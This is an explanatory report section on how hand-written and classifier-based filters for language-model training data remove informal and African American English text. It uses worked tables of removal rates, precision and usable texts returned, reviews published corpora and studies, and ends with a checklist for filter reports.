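Removal rates don't show whether the texts returned by dropping a rule are usable. Suppose readers who know informal English well judge every text that exactly one rule removes. Of the texts that only A removes, they find 105 of the 140 informal ones and 90 of the 360 formal ones usable. Dropping A therefore returns 195 usable texts and 305 unusable ones. The readers also find 66 of the 240 texts that only B removes usable, and 206 of the 280 that only C removes. Texts near A's threshold are better than average, with 120 of the 200 usable.

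| Change | Informal removed | Formal removed | Texts returned | Usable texts returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop A | 44% | 6% | 500 | 195 (39%) |
| Loosen A | 50% | 8.7% | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Drop A for informal texts only | 44% | 10% | 140 | 105 (75%) |
| Drop C | 48% | 8% | 280 | 206 (74%) |
| Require two rules to fire | 28% | 2% | 1,020 | 467 (46%) |
| Use a score, with A worth two points | 42% | 6% | 520 | 272 (52%) |
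| Read A's sole-rule removals and restore the usable ones | 47.5% | 9% | 195 | 195 (100%) |

Using the score gives nearly the same removal rates as dropping A, but it returns 77 more usable texts and 57 fewer unusable ones. An analyst who compared only survival would have little reason to prefer the score.

The choice also depends on how much harm an unusable text does. If it does h times as much harm as a usable text does good, dropping A is worthwhile only when h is below 195/305 = 0.64, and dropping C only when h is below 206/74 = 2.8. The value of h may differ between rules, because a page of menu items mostly wastes computing time, while a page of abuse may change how a model behaves.

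A rule's precision is the share of its removals that readers agree with. For this decision, the analyst should measure precision on the texts that only that rule removes, not on every text it fires on. Rule A's precision on its 500 sole-rule removals is 61%. If 90% of the other 431 texts it fires on are unusable, its precision on all 931 is 74%. The higher figure includes texts that other rules would remove even without A.

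The analyst also has to repeat the check after each change. Once the developer drops A, the number of informal texts that only B removes rises from 60 to 180. The 120 new ones previously failed both rules, and nobody has judged them yet.

Two of the most precise remedies in the table are hard to use on a whole crawl. In a corpus of a billion documents with the same proportions, readers would have to judge 50 million texts to restore the ones A wrongly removed. Dropping A only for informal texts would require labeling every document, so label errors would affect the corpus as well as the measurement. Exempting whole websites, such as known forums, is more practical.

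### Rules that developers have changed

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an English web corpus with a lenient punctuation rule, which removes a page only if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Dolma's cut-off is 50%. FineWeb's developers found the 12% threshold by comparing a better and a worse version of the same crawl, then tested the rule by training models on 28 billion tokens. The rule removed 10.14% of tokens. A page with 30% of its lines ending in punctuation would pass, but the missed-bus post, which has none, would still fail.

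Other developers have used training tests to decide which rules to keep. Soldaini and colleagues kept all the Gopher rules for Dolma but only the punctuation rule from C4. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested the rules from MADLAD, a multilingual corpus, and found that only two improved their data. One targets sentences with many capitalised words, and the other targets text that matches a list of suspicious patterns.

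*CuraWeb*, a July 2026 paper from the company Meituan, describes rules chosen by precision. The developers ran each rule on sample documents and used a model, with manual checks, to judge whether the removals were correct. They dropped five rules: the minimum word length, an upper limit on document length, the limits on bullets and ellipses, and what appears to be Gopher's stop-word minimum. They recalibrated three others:

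| Rule | Old threshold for removal | New threshold for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the document | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Symbols per word | more than 0.1 | more than 0.38 |
| Alphabetic share | below 80% | below 26% |

The new rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, or 87.3%, while the old ones would have kept 12.7 billion. A model-based filter then reduced the 34.2 billion to 23.2 billion. At least 10.5 billion documents therefore passed both new stages but would have failed the old rules.

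The developers wanted to save technical text, so they applied none of the rules to documents that their model classified as mathematics, science or code. They didn't measure dialects, but some of their changes would also help informal writing. The missed-bus post failed three Gopher rules, and it would pass CuraWeb's versions because it has 33 words, 79% of them contain a letter, and the stop-word minimum is gone.

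The model-based filter might still remove the post. It rejects any document that scores too low on any one of writing, coherence, completeness or safety, so it is another pass-all stack. It removed documents about online communities at a much higher rate than average. Measuring survival after only the hand-written rules would miss that loss.

CuraWeb's rules had an overall precision of 90%, but overall precision can stay high despite many errors in a small group. If AAE made up 0.1% of the removed documents, overall precision would change by no more than 0.1 percentage points even if every one of those removals were a mistake.

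The same pipeline uses a score to remove near-duplicates. Each close match between two documents adds 2 to 8 points, with closer matches adding more. The program removes a document only if its total exceeds 10, so one match is never enough. For the closest matches, the false-positive rate fell from 37.5% to 28.0%.

### Letting a classifier restore text

Since people can't read billions of removed pages, some developers use a classifier to decide which ones to keep. *Nemotron-CC* reports that conventional heuristic filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier for educational value had rated highly. The developers then exempted high-scoring text from those filters. A model trained with this exemption scored 57.5 on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 54.1 for a model trained only on text that passed the filters. The model trained with the exemption had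 a slightly lower average on nine other benchmarks, at 60.6 compared with 60.9.

This exemption probably wouldn't restore much AAE. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected with the same classifier, had the smallest share of AAE among the 12 corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, at 0.0009% of documents. The result also depends heavily on the choice of classifier. When the Nemotron-CC developers compared two classifiers on one crawl snapshot, only 10.1% of the documents selected by at least one classifier were selected by both.

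A classifier can raise benchmark scores without selecting the intended kind of text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers work by discarding bad text, not by keeping text that resembles the good examples they were trained on. A developer who uses a classifier to restore a dialect should therefore have speakers of that dialect read a sample of the text it selects.

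### What the blocklist removed and what it missed

There are good reasons to filter offensive text. Deas and colleagues also asked their AAE-speaking annotators whether the AAE texts were appropriate for a language model to generate and whether they reinforced stereotypes. Inappropriate texts and stereotyping texts were both more common in the version of C4 without the blocklist, so the list did remove some of what it was meant to. But the annotators still judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in the filtered version inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many of these texts contained respelled or partly censored swear words that the list didn't match.

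These percentages depend heavily on who the annotators were. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes. It was much higher, at 0.747, when the same annotators judged whether a text contained AAE features. A developer who uses such judgements to restore text should therefore rely on more than one annotator and publish their disagreements as well as the average.

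Text that a model shouldn't generate may still help it understand people. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. That preference doesn't mean they wanted chatbots to misunderstand AAE.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students could also describe the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the training-data filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so this doesn't mean the filters' precision is 11.5%. The students agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

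They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. A single label such as "toxic" may therefore not be enough to decide whether to remove a sentence. An audit of a blocklist could also ask readers whether keeping a text would do harm and whether removing it would.

### Effects on trained models

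In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of selecting text. Removing the 9% of C4 that a classifier rated lowest in quality improved question answering by 2.5% on average. Even a filter that removed more than half of the text gave a small improvement. But filtering for quality also made the models more likely to generate toxic text.

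Toxicity filters had the opposite effects, reducing toxic output but making the models worse at recognising toxicity. The strictest filter, which removed 39% of C4, also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed. Longpre and colleagues didn't test dialects, but they cite earlier warnings that detoxification can make models worse at handling the language of underrepresented groups.

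*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the effect of toxic text from the effect of having less text. It studied small models trained on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much. This is good evidence that filtering toxic text can help, at least in small models and when the labels are right.

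The researchers also had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites introduced the language model's own biases. Another drawback is that rewriting could replace a text's dialect while keeping its meaning.

*SLAyiNG* (2025) compared the scores that Dolma's filters gave to examples of queer slang with how well a one-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicted them. It found no significant correlation for toxicity scores, but it reports that terms with lower quality scores were harder for the model to predict. The paper suggests that quality filters might be why such slang is missing from training data. But unusual words could get low quality scores and be hard to predict even if no filter had removed them, so the correlation doesn't show that filtering was the cause.

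Unusable text may do less harm to larger models. Mohri and colleagues added documents with scrambled word order to unfiltered web text. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as original text. Random strings of letters did little lasting harm to the larger models.

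This would make h small for a developer with plenty of computing power, and strengthen the case for looser rules. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token crawl would beat training on a rule-filtered version only once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited. They mainly measured how well models predict text, so their results don't show whether unfiltered text makes a model more abusive.

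None of these experiments trained models with and without a hand-written rule and then tested them on AAE. They give a developer reasons to consider a looser set of filter rules, but they don't show how much AAE speakers would benefit.

### What to require in a filter report

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish each word list along with how often it flags content about different identity groups. These rates would show whether a list flags content about some groups more often than others, but not how much of a group's text survives the full stack of filters.

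A developer who can't release the documents can still release document and token counts for each firing pattern, broken down by group. A reviewer can use those counts to recalculate the pass rates, joint survival, both products and the sole-rule removals, but the other items need separate evidence.

| What the report should include | Sign that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| A sample drawn before any filter, including the language filter | The sample has no texts that are too short for the length rule |
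| Every rule's verdict on every sampled document | The number of documents tested falls from one rule to the next |
| Joint survival for each group, in documents and in tokens | A group's survival is higher than its lowest pass rate in the same unit |
| The accuracy of the group labels, checked on both kept and removed texts | Annotators saw only the released corpus |
| A margin of error and the number of websites | The margin treats pages as independent although the analyst sampled whole websites |
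| The own-rate and pooled-rate products, reported separately | The report claims that independence "understates removal" without saying whose pass rates it used |
| Sole-rule removals from the finished stack | The figures change when whole-document rules run in a different order |
| Readers' judgements of those removals, by group, with their level of agreement | One precision figure covers the whole corpus |
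| Survival after all later stages have run again | The report counts returned texts before a model-based filter has tested them |
| Tests of trained models on the group's own writing | The only results come from general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks |
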